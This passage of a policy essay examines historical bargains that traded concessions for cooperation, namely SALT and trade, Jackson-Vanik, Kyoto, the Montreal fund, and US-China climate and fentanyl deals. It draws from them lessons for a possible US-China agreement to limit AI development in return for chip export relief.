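| Lend-lease settlement | September 1972 | Moscow to repay $722 million for US aid in the Second World War |
| Trade agreement | 18 October 1972 | Normal US tariffs on Soviet goods, if Congress agreed |

The first two together are known as SALT I. Normal tariffs meant most-favoured-nation status, the rates that the United States charged most other countries. The two sides signed no economic agreement at the summit. Nikolai Patolichev, the Soviet trade minister, asked for a $500 million credit line to finance his grain purchases and then for better proposals, and Rogers answered that he had brought nothing to offer. The two sides also haggled over the wartime debt, with Washington starting at $1 billion including interest and Moscow at $200 million.

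After the summit, Soviet buyers quietly bought over $1 billion of American grain at low prices. The purchases used up most of the surplus and pushed up prices in the United States. Kissinger admitted that Moscow had outwitted the Americans.

The package was safer for Washington than a chip deal would be, because the Soviet Union couldn't use wheat to build missiles. The United States and its allies also kept CoCom, the joint regime that restricted sales of computers and other militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc. CoCom lasted until 1994, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of the regime.

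### Did trade buy the arms limits?

The timing suggests that trade did little to win Soviet agreement to arms limits. About thirteen months before the SALT signing, Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviets had "yielded 98 percent," according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). He was trying to cheer up the president, and the hardest argument, over submarine missiles, was still to come. But Washington had not yet offered a trade agreement, and it still had not signed one when Brezhnev accepted the limits.

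Moscow had other reasons to sign. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who helped prepare the summit and later defected, wrote that Soviet leaders wanted it at least as much as the Americans did, partly because of Nixon's opening to China. He added that a new generation of Soviet commanders saw SALT as a chance to spend less on strategic weapons and narrow the technological gap. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a member of Kissinger's staff, agreed about China but doubted that the Soviets had hoped to spend less, because their arms spending never levelled off. Soviet leaders also valued a declaration of principles signed at the summit, which they read as American recognition that the two countries were equals.

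The arms agreement itself gave Moscow much of what it received in return for accepting limits. It allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 submarine missiles and the United States up to 710, and it froze an existing Soviet lead in land-based launchers. When Kissinger first suggested a higher Soviet submarine total, Dobrynin was puzzled that the Americans wanted such an unequal deal and asked what the "angle" was.

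Some evidence suggests that trade helped secure the arms limits. Brezhnev asked for trade and SALT together, and Nixon told him that progress elsewhere would help win congressional support for trade. The prospect of trade may also have given Soviet leaders one more reason to overlook Haiphong. But the best test came later, when Congress withheld the normal tariffs that Nixon had promised. Moscow rejected the trade agreement but kept to SALT I. In September 1977, shortly before the five-year freeze expired, both governments said they would continue to observe it. Moscow could still buy American grain, but it plainly didn't regard the arms limits as something it had given in exchange for lower tariffs.

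### Congress adds a condition

In August 1972 the Soviet government imposed an exit tax on educated emigrants, most of them Jews. A graduate of Moscow State University had to pay 12,200 roubles, about seven years' average salary. On 4 October, two weeks before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the trade agreement, Senator Henry Jackson introduced an amendment that would deny normal tariff rates to communist countries that restricted emigration. Representative Charles Vanik sponsored it in the House.

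The threat worked at first. By the time Jackson reintroduced his amendment in April 1973, Moscow had suspended the tax, though the White House was slow to tell Senate leaders. In May Brezhnev told Kissinger that he would try to keep Jewish emigration at about 40,000 a year. Jackson pressed on, and in December the House voted 319 to 80 to add the amendment to a trade bill that Nixon badly wanted.

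During 1974 Kissinger carried messages between Jackson and the Soviet government. Moscow was willing to let more people leave if it could do so quietly, but Jackson publicised the terms. Congress also capped new government-backed loans to the Soviet Union at $300 million, which reduced the economic benefit of the deal just as it became politically harder for Moscow to accept. President Ford signed the bill on 3 January 1975. The law let a president waive the tariff penalty each year if he had received assurances on emigration. A week later Moscow refused to give any, and Kissinger announced that the trade agreement could not take effect.

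Kissinger claimed in his memoirs, excerpted in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, that quiet diplomacy had raised Jewish emigration from 400 a year in 1968 to 35,000 by 1973. Emigration then fell to about 21,000 in 1974 and 13,000 in 1975. The decline began before the amendment became law, so the law can't fully explain it. Emigration recovered to a record of about 51,000 in 1979, with the amendment still in force, and fell to around 1,000 a year by the mid-1980s. It seems to have followed the general state of relations more closely than it followed the law.

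Jackson made a serious argument that a government whose people were free to leave would have to treat them better, and the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov supported him. The threat helped end the exit tax. But Jackson answered to American voters, and he had less to lose than Kissinger if the trade agreement collapsed. Kissinger complained that critics of linkage "went us one better" by extending it to Soviet emigration. He and Nixon had presented normal trade as a favour that Moscow must earn, and they had no way to stop Congress from demanding more in return.

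Conditions set by Congress do not always spoil a deal. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in 1972, Jackson won a resolution asking that any future treaty give the United States equal numbers. Ford and Kissinger used the resolution at Vladivostok in November 1974, telling Brezhnev that Americans would not accept less. Brezhnev agreed to equal ceilings of 2,400 launchers and dropped his demand to count American weapons based in Europe. He could meet this condition without appearing to take orders about how he governed his own country, because it concerned the weapons under negotiation.

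A condition written into law is also hard to remove. Congress did not lift the Jackson-Vanik amendment for Russia until 2012, more than twenty years after the Soviet Union collapsed. A president who promised China chip relief would face the same difficulty if Congress passed its current bills on chip exports.

### SALT II, Africa and Afghanistan

President Carter came to office in 1977 hoping to negotiate a second treaty, SALT II, on its merits. The Soviet Union then flew weapons and Cuban troops to Ethiopia, which was fighting Somalia over the Ogaden region. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, wanted to penalize Moscow for this and argued that the intervention would damage the prospects for SALT. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the treaty too valuable to hold back over Soviet actions in Africa.

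Vance could keep the link out of his negotiating position, but the treaty still needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* recounts that American officials warned Moscow that senators would want to see Soviet restraint in regional conflicts. Washington also spent weeks seeking assurances that Soviet fighter aircraft in Cuba could not carry nuclear weapons. Some American diplomats believed that the decision to open full relations with China in January 1979 delayed the summit, but Brzezinski blamed unresolved treaty questions, such as the coding of signals from missile tests.

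Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan that December, and Carter then asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty. The Senate never voted on it, although nothing in the treaty concerned Afghanistan. If an arms agreement is tied to the two countries' whole relationship, any dispute between them can make it fail, even one that starts after the agreement is signed.

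Kissinger would answer that the negotiators don't create this exposure. The letter of February 1969, which he had cleared with Nixon, argued that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another "cannot long be sustained simultaneously". On this view, Carter's experience supports linkage. He tried to keep arms control separate and still lost his treaty because of a distant war, without having first used the treaty to restrain Moscow.

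Kissinger's argument is persuasive about the Senate, which will judge a rival's conduct as a whole whatever a president says. It is less persuasive about whether cooperation can survive a confrontation, because SALT I survived the mining of Haiphong, a more direct clash between the two powers than Afghanistan was. The Soviet leadership, the injured party in 1972, could decide in private to tolerate the mining, but when the United States was the injured party in 1980, Carter needed the votes of 67 senators for SALT II.

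Although SALT II was never ratified, both governments largely kept to its limits until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986. Each thought the limits were worth having as long as the other observed them. A government that accepted AI limits only in return for chips would lose its reason to observe them as soon as a dispute stopped the chip deliveries.

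## Payments to reluctant parties in the Kyoto and Montreal agreements

Soviet leaders had their own reasons for wanting the missile limits of 1972, so that bargain is weak evidence about how to win over a government that isn't very worried. Two environmental treaties are better evidence. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could not take effect without Russia, whose government showed little concern about global warming. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer would eventually have failed without China and India, which put economic growth first. In both cases, the more worried countries offered something in return for joining.

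### Russia's veto over Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set the first binding numerical limits on countries' greenhouse gas emissions. These applied only to industrial countries, which promised to bring their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. China, later Washington's main counterpart in climate diplomacy, had no limit.

Under Article 25, the Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Such a rule protects early joiners from having to limit themselves while their competitors do nothing. It also lets any country with a large enough share of emissions block the treaty.

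At first no single country could block the Kyoto Protocol, which needed ratification by industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had the largest share, 36.1 per cent, and the others could still reach 63.9 per cent without it. President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya's *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol* puts Russia's share at 17.4 per cent. Without Russia, the remaining countries could reach only 46.5 per cent, so the treaty could no longer take effect unless Russia ratified it.

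Russia only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, which was easy because the collapse of Soviet industry had already taken them far below it. In 1999 they were 38 per cent lower. Russia could also sell its unused allowance to countries that exceeded their limits. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, cite estimates from 2001 that put the possible income at $4 billion to $35 billion a year, although American withdrawal reduced the likely demand. They think the real puzzle is why Russia took so long to ratify.

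Russian officials gave contradictory signals for two years. In September 2002 the prime minister said Russia would ratify the treaty in the very near future, while a deputy economics minister complained that Russia lacked an economic incentive. A year later President Putin opened a climate conference in Moscow without giving a date for ratification. His economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, said the treaty would doom Russia to poverty and later compared it to Auschwitz. Illarionov calculated that Russia could stay within its limit only if its economy grew by no more than 1.25 per cent a year. Most economists disagreed. A team at the campaign group Environmental Defense found that Russia would use only 86 per cent of its allowance even if its economy doubled by 2012.

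Meanwhile, Russia was trying to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). It had applied in 1993 and had to agree terms with each interested member, including the EU, its largest trading partner. By October 2003 the EU had six demands left, all about energy, according to Euromoney's *EU clears path to WTO accession*. Russian industry paid $27–28 for a thousand cubic metres of gas while Europe paid over $100, and the EU considered this an unfair advantage for Russian manufacturers.

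The EU and Russia signed their WTO agreement at a summit in Moscow on 21 May 2004. Putin said that the EU had "met us halfway" and that Russia would speed up its ratification of Kyoto. His cabinet sent the treaty to the Duma that autumn, which approved it by 334 votes to 73 on 22 October. Kyoto took effect on 16 February 2005.

### How deliberate was the trade?

EU commissioner Günter Verheugen anticipated this exchange in January 2004, when he told a committee of the German parliament that Russia seemed to want easier conditions for joining the WTO in return for ratifying Kyoto. He described this as more a political package than a formal link. That April, the economist Anders Åslund recommended in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2004) that Putin offer roughly the same exchange.

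The EU also retreated from some of its demands. It had wanted Russian industry to pay the export price for gas, but settled for $37–42 by 2006 and $49–57 by 2010. The EU also gave Russia until 2007 to open its telecoms market and until 2013 to reform the fees it charged foreign airlines for flying over its territory, according to press analysis collected by European Sources Online. Pascal Lamy, the EU's trade commissioner, admitted that European banks and insurers still couldn't open branches freely in Russia, according to Agence Europe's *Lamy regrets Russia's refusal to open up its banking and insurance market* (2004).

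However, Putin said at the summit that Russia's WTO bid and the Kyoto Protocol were not linked, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid*. The EU may also have given up less than it seemed to. Before the deal, Lamy's spokeswoman had asked only that gas prices cover production costs and a minimum profit, and the final terms did that. An EU announcement, which a Dutch website published as *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO* (2004), described the new prices as "in line with Russia's own energy strategy". Russia also accepted ceilings on its tariffs, averaging 7.6 per cent for industrial goods.

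The EU's final demand on gas was modest, and Russia met it by promising what it already planned to do. If the EU made concessions to secure Russia's ratification, it did so mainly by dropping its earlier, larger demands, which it might never have won anyway.

Henry and Sundstrom conclude that Putin delayed partly to learn what the treaty would cost and partly to extract rewards on other issues, while presenting Russia as a cooperative power. They argue that he let critics near him keep talking because the uncertainty helped him obtain inducements. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya also think the hostile talk was probably a negotiating tactic. Illarionov kept attacking the treaty after Russia had ratified it, so he probably meant what he said, but the government could still have used his criticism to appear reluctant.

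Putin would probably have ratified eventually and used the wait to improve his terms elsewhere. If so, the EU got the treaty into force sooner, but it didn't get lower Russian emissions, because Russia's limit was well above what it expected to emit. A training ceiling set too high to bind Chinese developers would have the same weakness.

Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol within six months of the summit but did not join the WTO until 2012. It first had to agree terms with the United States, China and others. In December 2010 the EU had to back the bid again after a separate dispute over tariffs, according to The Moscow Times' *EU Backs WTO Accession Bid* (2010). The EU could promise its own support but not membership. Washington would have a similar problem if it promised to ease export controls on chipmaking tools when doing so also required Dutch or Japanese consent.

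### The ozone fund and the trade bans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once standard chemicals in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut their use of CFCs and gave poorer countries ten extra years.

China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol because they wanted industrial countries to pay all the extra costs of switching from CFCs to other chemicals (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). Rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 per cent of the CFCs, and India in particular thought that those who had caused the problem should solve it.

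A spokesman for China's environmental agency said that the Chinese would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but that China would go on producing the chemicals because the call for modernisation was "so irresistible". In the terms of the payment formula, China saw the danger but valued what it would have to give up more than it valued avoiding that danger.

Neither China nor India could block the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989 without them. Their leverage came from how much their CFC use could grow. They used only a small fraction of the world's CFCs, but they had over a third of its people, and their demand was growing fast. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Pfluger cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four kept to the treaty's terms.

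The Montreal Protocol's members met in London in June 1990 and agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund for poorer countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records an interim fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, to which members could add up to $80 million as more countries joined. The United States had the largest share, at a quarter of the total, or about $13.3 million a year. Britain offered at least $9 million over the three years, or $15 million if other major consumers joined.

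The fund would pay "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of complying with the treaty, such as converting factories, closing others early, buying patents, retraining workers and importing substitute chemicals. Rich countries also promised to transfer the best available substitutes and related technology on fair terms. This mattered to Indian officials, who feared depending on foreign manufacturers. Rich and poor countries would have seven seats each on the committee running the fund, and neither group could outvote the other.

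The London amendments also tied poorer countries' obligations to the help they received. A country that had taken all practicable steps but couldn't comply because it had received too little money or technology could notify the secretariat. Other members then had to meet to consider its case before they could start proceedings against it. A country that wasn't paid therefore had a recognised way to suspend its obligations without leaving the treaty.

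Countries that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol faced trade bans. From January 1990, members had to stop importing the main CFCs and related chemicals from non-members, and from January 1993 they had to stop exporting these chemicals to them. They also had to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-members. By 1994 they had to consider whether to extend the ban to goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. A non-member risked losing its foreign supplies of the chemicals and many of its export customers.

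Even then, the Chinese and Indian delegates in London promised only to recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China announced at a meeting in June 1991 that it would join, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. The members enlarged the interim fund to $200 million at the same meeting. India joined in 1992.

Pfluger considers the side payments the main reason that China and India joined, but the trade bans mattered too, and they influenced different companies. Chinese refrigerator makers exported heavily and wanted to stay competitive abroad. Foam makers sold mostly at home, so they had little reason to switch until the fund gave them money. In India, where two-thirds of users were small or informal businesses, few officials or companies wanted the treaty. Pfluger thinks that India joined because membership was the best way to get the aid and avoid the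 bans. The offer of aid and the threat of bans came together, so it is impossible to tell from this history whether either would have been enough alone.

The payments have continued. The members gave the fund $510 million for 1994 to 1996, and in November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years. An expert panel had estimated that the fund needed between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Paying in instalments gave poorer countries a continuing reason to comply, but the members have had to renegotiate the sum every three years.

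### Vetoes, threats and the choice of payment

Russia's bargaining power came from a rule that others had written and from the American decision to leave, and had little to do with how much Russia would emit. Most of that power disappeared once Russia ratified. Kyoto also had no trade bans against outsiders, so Russia risked little by waiting except the money it might earn from selling allowances.

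The ozone treaty's threat of trade bans made waiting expensive for countries outside it, which may help explain why its members had to pay only for those countries' costs. In the starting case of the bargaining example, that would mean paying B about 10 instead of 35. The threat was also believable because members' own industries were already giving up CFCs, so the bans would cost them little. Throttling China's AI development would cost American chipmakers and their suppliers much more.

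The concessions to reluctant parties in the two treaties didn't make the danger much worse. Russia's easier path into the WTO didn't raise its emissions limit, although the EU did give up some energy savings by accepting cheaper Russian gas. The ozone fund paid to replace the dangerous chemicals. Some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and members agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

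Offering AI chips would be much riskier than either of these. The EU's concession to Russia is closer to a tariff cut, and the nearest equivalent to the ozone fund would be help with the costs of compliance, such as paying to install chips that count their own operations. That help might be too small to interest Beijing, since the main loss from an AI limit would be the models that Chinese companies didn't build.

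### Where the comparison fails

Pfluger doubts that the ozone treaty is a template even for other environmental problems. He expects its model to fail wherever there is no clear and feasible side payment balanced by a threat of sanctions. One major potential contributor also told the London meeting that the fund should not be a precedent for other negotiations.

Under the Montreal trade bans, a country that stayed out would have faced all the members, 54 of which attended the London meeting. An AI limit between two countries would lack that pressure, so the United States would need its allies to put similar pressure on China. Each of the two parties would also have a veto from the start, so China would already have the power that Russia gained over Kyoto only after another country withdrew.

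The harm from CFCs was also measurable. By 1990 scientists had recorded severe ozone losses over Antarctica and smaller ones over the middle latitudes, and delegates generally agreed that the data were conclusive. Scientists can also check countries' reported emissions against measurements of the atmosphere. At the November 2026 meeting, members discussed a gap between reported and observed emissions of one greenhouse gas, HFC-23. No comparable measurement would reveal a secret training run. An engineer could also estimate the price of converting a foam factory, but nobody can say how much China would lose by forgoing AGI.

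Finally, unlike American and Chinese AI developers, the payers and payees weren't racing each other for the same technology. Negotiators in London didn't fear that converting India's refrigerator factories would help it overtake the United States, and the EU lost nothing strategically important if Russia's economy grew.

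## Climate and fentanyl: what Beijing asked for its cooperation

Washington has recently wanted China's help with two problems that worried it more than they worried Beijing. The Biden administration asked China to act on climate change but declined to offer concessions in return. To get help with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid behind more than half of American overdose deaths, it took a Chinese police laboratory off the Entity List in November 2023, and China resumed the counter-narcotics work it had suspended. This directly traded export-control relief for cooperation, though much less was at stake than in an AI bargain. In 2025 the Trump administration instead used a tariff to press China on fentanyl.

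### The oasis and the desert

John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, went to Tianjin in September 2021 to ask China to do more about its emissions. Washington hoped to keep climate separate from its disputes with China over trade and human rights, but Beijing thought the issues belonged together, according to a Reuters report, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*.

Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, spoke to Kerry by video link on 1 September. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021) records him as saying that the Americans wanted climate to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later become desert too. He told Washington to respond to the "two lists" and "three bottom lines" that Chinese diplomats had presented in July. The lists named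 American policies that Beijing wanted ended, such as sanctions on Chinese officials, and individual cases it wanted resolved. Under the bottom lines, Washington was not to challenge China's political system, obstruct its development or infringe its sovereignty, which for Beijing includes Taiwan.

No American president would have conceded all that for climate talks. Shi wrote in *Climate crisis*, a South China Morning Post commentary, that Beijing saw climate diplomacy as part of a grand bargain and that Biden's refusal to trade concessions for climate cooperation left Kerry in an almost impossible position. But two months after Wang's warning, China signed a joint climate declaration with the United States in Glasgow and promised a national plan to cut methane. Beijing hadn't received what Wang asked for, so he was probably expressing a grievance more than setting a condition.

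Then Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On 5 August 2022 the Chinese Foreign Ministry cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended five other kinds of cooperation, including climate talks and counter-narcotics. Kerry and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, complained that stopping the climate talks punished the whole world. A ministry spokesman replied that the suspension was a legitimate countermeasure to Pelosi's visit. Biden couldn't forbid Pelosi to travel, so, as with SALT II, the negotiators had little control over the event that stopped their work.

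The climate talks resumed after Biden met Xi in Bali that November, and neither government announced an American concession in return. Beijing got a leaders' meeting and Biden's assurance that US policy on Taiwan hadn't changed, which he would have given anyway. A year later, in a joint statement at Sunnylands in California, both governments said their 2035 climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases, not only carbon dioxide. China had published its methane plan the week before.

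President Trump began withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement in January 2025. That September, Xi announced a 2035 target of cutting all greenhouse gas emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak. China thus kept its Sunnylands promise even though the White House no longer wanted it to. It has its own reasons to cut emissions, including a huge clean-energy industry. Beijing lost little by suspending its talks with Kerry, because its climate policy did not depend on them. For the same reason, US concessions would probably have produced few extra emissions cuts.

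### Precursors, and how cooperation broke down

Laboratories make fentanyl from simpler chemicals called precursors. China sells more chemicals than any other country, and the industry that supplies traffickers also supplies makers of medicines, pesticides and plastics. Governments restrict a chemical by "scheduling" it, adding it to a legal list so that companies need permission to make or sell it. Traffickers can then switch to a chemical that isn't on the list.

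China first responded to American complaints by controlling fentanyl itself. Xi promised Trump this in December 2018, at the meeting where Trump postponed a tariff increase on Chinese goods, and China has controlled all fentanyl-related drugs as a class since 1 May 2019. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl that US authorities seized from incoming shipments in 2016 and 2017 came from China. Since the ban, they have found almost none coming directly from there. Mexican criminal groups took over production, using Chinese precursors, and American deaths continued to rise until 2023.

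In late 2019 a Chinese court sentenced nine people for smuggling fentanyl to the United States, the first convictions from a joint investigation. In mid-2020 the US Commerce Department put the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security, on the Entity List over alleged abuses of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. American suppliers could no longer sell the institute most goods. American officials told Semafor that Chinese cooperation on drugs deteriorated badly from that point (*Inside the U.S.-China feud over fentanyl*, 2023).

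The two governments exchanged demands. In November 2021 the Americans asked China to watch sales of precursors more closely and find out who was buying them. In March 2022 the Chinese asked Washington to lift the sanctions on the institute and its narcotics laboratory, to criticise Beijing less in public, and to schedule fentanyl-related drugs permanently as a class, as China had. They reached no agreement. Rahul Gupta, Biden's drug policy director, later called Pelosi's visit a "pretext" for a withdrawal that was already under way. (Congress did schedule the drugs permanently in 2025, for its own reasons.)

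### A police laboratory for cooperation

Washington at first refused China's main demand, which was to reverse the listing. Before Blinken's 2023 visit to Beijing, a senior State Department official said there were several reasons for the listing and that "just un-listing it isn't going to happen", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Biden Admin Vows To 'Make Every Effort' To Cooperate With China*. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had made the removal a precondition for restarting joint work.

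House Republicans objected before any deal was reached. In a letter, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) and others accused Beijing of linking unrelated issues and using American lives as a bargaining chip. They argued that international law already required China to cooperate. The UN drugs commission had voted in March 2022 to control three fentanyl precursors, which China had not yet scheduled. The signatories said they were considering a law to stop the administration from lifting sanctions in exchange for cooperation.

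Biden and Xi agreed to resume counter-narcotics work when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, and the institute came off the Entity List the next day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023) did not mention fentanyl. In *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*, Ching (2023) reported that the State Department's spokesman called the listing "a barrier" to cooperation on fentanyl and said that removing it was appropriate "given the steps China was willing to take". Under the bureau's procedure, officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so the Pentagon had to agree.

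Commerce officials defended the trade before a House subcommittee soon afterwards. One said that the listing had been an obstacle and that some Chinese companies had already stopped operating, but that it was too early to measure results. Representative Cory Mills called the trade a "dangerous precedent" and asked whether Washington would next take Huawei off the list in return for help on climate change, according to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis until institute was removed*. A group of senators including JD Vance, now vice president, demanded that the institute go back on the list.

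China's drug agency warned exporters within days of the summit, and a joint working group met in Beijing in January 2024. After the summit, Chinese police arrested about 300 people, and China moved to restrict about 55 more synthetic substances. The Chinese embassy says the government closed 286 companies and removed about 160,000 advertisements between October 2023 and August 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) reports these figures and also quotes an employee of a Chinese chemical company saying it was still "not much trouble" to sell controlled chemicals abroad.

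Prosecutions are a harder test of China's cooperation. In March 2025, a US embassy official said China had not notified Washington of any fentanyl convictions since 2019, according to Fortune's *China says US owes big thank you on fentanyl, urges talks* (2025). China has acted against a named company in one well-documented case. In November 2024, US prosecutors indicted Hubei Aoks, a chemical supplier, and the Chinese ministry told them it had made arrests and dissolved the firm.

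### The fentanyl tariff

On 1 February 2025, President Trump imposed an extra 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, citing Beijing's failure to stop money launderers and suppliers of fentanyl precursors. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict commerce in a declared emergency. He doubled the rate in March. Beijing said the tariff damaged counter-narcotics cooperation.

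In April 2025 the administration wanted more than precursor controls before it would lift the tariff, including criminal charges against fentanyl producers. It settled for less when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed a wider trade truce, in which Washington halved the fentanyl tariff to 10 per cent. The White House said that China would stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and strictly control exports of others worldwide. *China Secures Favorable U.S. Trade Deal, New Escalations Still Likely* (2025), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, calls China's promise on precursors vague and notes that Beijing had made it before.

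Less than four months later, on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 law doesn't authorise import duties, which struck down what remained of the fentanyl tariff. The administration imposed replacement tariffs the same day under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That section concerns balance-of-payments problems, so the new duties had no legal connection to drugs.

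Beijing added more chemicals to its precursor restrictions in May and again in September. If it had imposed the restrictions only to get relief from the fentanyl tariff, it could have stopped in February.

| Date | What China restricted | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2019 | All fentanyl-related drugs as a class | Five months after Xi's promise to Trump |
| 1 September 2024 | Seven chemicals, including three fentanyl precursors | Ten months after the Entity List removal |
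| 20 July 2025 | Two more fentanyl precursors | Fentanyl tariff at 20 per cent |
| November 2025 | Exports of 13 precursors to the US, Canada and Mexico | Days after the Busan meeting |
| May 2026 | Exports of three more to the same countries | Trump's visit to Beijing |
| September 2026 | Exports of additional chemicals | Another Trump-Xi meeting |

Except for the July 2025 step, the recent measures closely follow the leaders' meetings. Beijing seems to use them to improve the atmosphere at summits, and it may also fear new tariffs under other laws. In either case, the bargain lasted longer than Washington's concession.

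Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a House subcommittee in *China’s Role in America’s Fentanyl Crisis* that the May additions are evidence that Beijing can move quickly when fentanyl reaches the leaders' agenda. But Liu said the test is whether longer lists lead to refused licences, seizures, prosecutions and blocked payments, and that there is little public evidence of these. The cases Beijing has publicised this summer aren't about fentanyl. In August a court jailed a father and son for selling controlled stimulants, three years after an American tip. The same month, police arrested 21 people in a joint case with the FBI over precursors for synthetic cannabinoids, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026).

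### Did fewer Americans die because of it?

US deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, peaked at 77,695 in the year to June 2023. They fell to 47,735 in 2024 and, on provisional figures, to 37,393 in 2025. If Chinese enforcement caused much of that fall, Washington gained far more than it gave up by delisting a laboratory.

In the 2026 Science paper *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues argued that the illicit trade suffered a major disruption from mid-2023, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Fentanyl seizures by US agents were falling, and so was the purity of the seized drug. Reddit users wrote more about shortages. Deaths also fell in Canada, which gets precursors from China but has very different drug policies from the United States.

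The timing is a problem for this explanation because deaths began to fall months before the summit of November 2023. Keith Humphreys, a co-author of the paper, suggests that China may have started its crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies the drug trade at the Brookings Institution, doubts this because relations were tense at the time and Beijing would have wanted to publicise its enforcement.

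*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, September 2026) challenged the purity evidence by comparing it with deaths in each region. Between July 2022 and September 2023 the measured purity of fentanyl powder doubled, from 12.8 to 25.8 per cent, yet the death rate fell by 45 per cent in the Midwest and rose only in the West. From late 2023 purity and deaths fell together, but deaths also moved in step with inflation and consumer confidence, which have no direct effect on overdoses. The purity figures were also skewed because US agents had temporarily concentrated on testing large wholesale seizures. Dasgupta and colleagues think that local drops in purity may have reduced local deaths, but that the national fall also needs other explanations, such as treatment and fewer people starting to use opioids.

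So the Entity List trade can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. American drug officials report that some Chinese suppliers have become reluctant to sell controlled precursors abroad and that many fentanyl producers in Mexico may be struggling to get them. Another study, *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, associated the shrinking share of fentanyl in US drug seizures with about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9 per cent of the fall in opioid deaths up to autumn 2024. If Chinese enforcement caused even a tenth of that reduction, it would have saved about 400 lives a year.

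### Sold three times, or bought cheaply

Henrietta Levin, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, says Beijing has sold counter-narcotics cooperation to the United States at least three times in a decade. NDTV's *Trump Tries Old Tactic With China On Fentanyl* reports that she was criticising the Trump administration for accepting yet another working group after Busan. The bargains of 2018, 2023 and 2025 fit her description. Felbab-Brown gives a reason to expect more of them. She writes in Brookings' *The fentanyl pipeline and China's role in the US opioid crisis* that China offers police cooperation to countries with which it has or wants good relations, withdraws it when relations worsen, and expects tangible rewards for it.

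Beijing has also sought concessions for steps it was already obliged to take. The three fentanyl precursors it scheduled in September 2024 were the ones the UN commission had voted to control two and a half years earlier. When it added two more in July 2025, it completed its obligations under the UN's 1988 drug trafficking convention.

But Washington got something different each time, first a ban on the finished drugs, then controls on the main precursors, then export licences for shipments to North America. Each step moved further up the supply chain, partly because traffickers had adapted to the last one. An AI limit could need similar changes if developers learned to match a capped model through distillation or better algorithms. Washington would then want a new rule, and Beijing could ask for a new concession.

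The United States also gave up little in these concessions. A forensic laboratory's access to American equipment gave China little military advantage, so k in the bargaining example was very low. The main harm was to the campaign against abuses in Xinjiang. Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur human rights lawyer, accepted that fentanyl was a grave concern but objected that the persecution of Uyghurs was one too. The tariff cut was an even smaller concession, since the administration had created the tariff only nine months before and American importers had been paying it.

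Beijing could accept small concessions for its cooperation on fentanyl because it gave up little. The companies that supply traffickers are a small part of China's vast chemical industry, and closing a few hundred of them did not hurt the country strategically. China's leading AI laboratories matter far more to it, so the fentanyl deals are a poor guide to how much it would want in return for limiting them.

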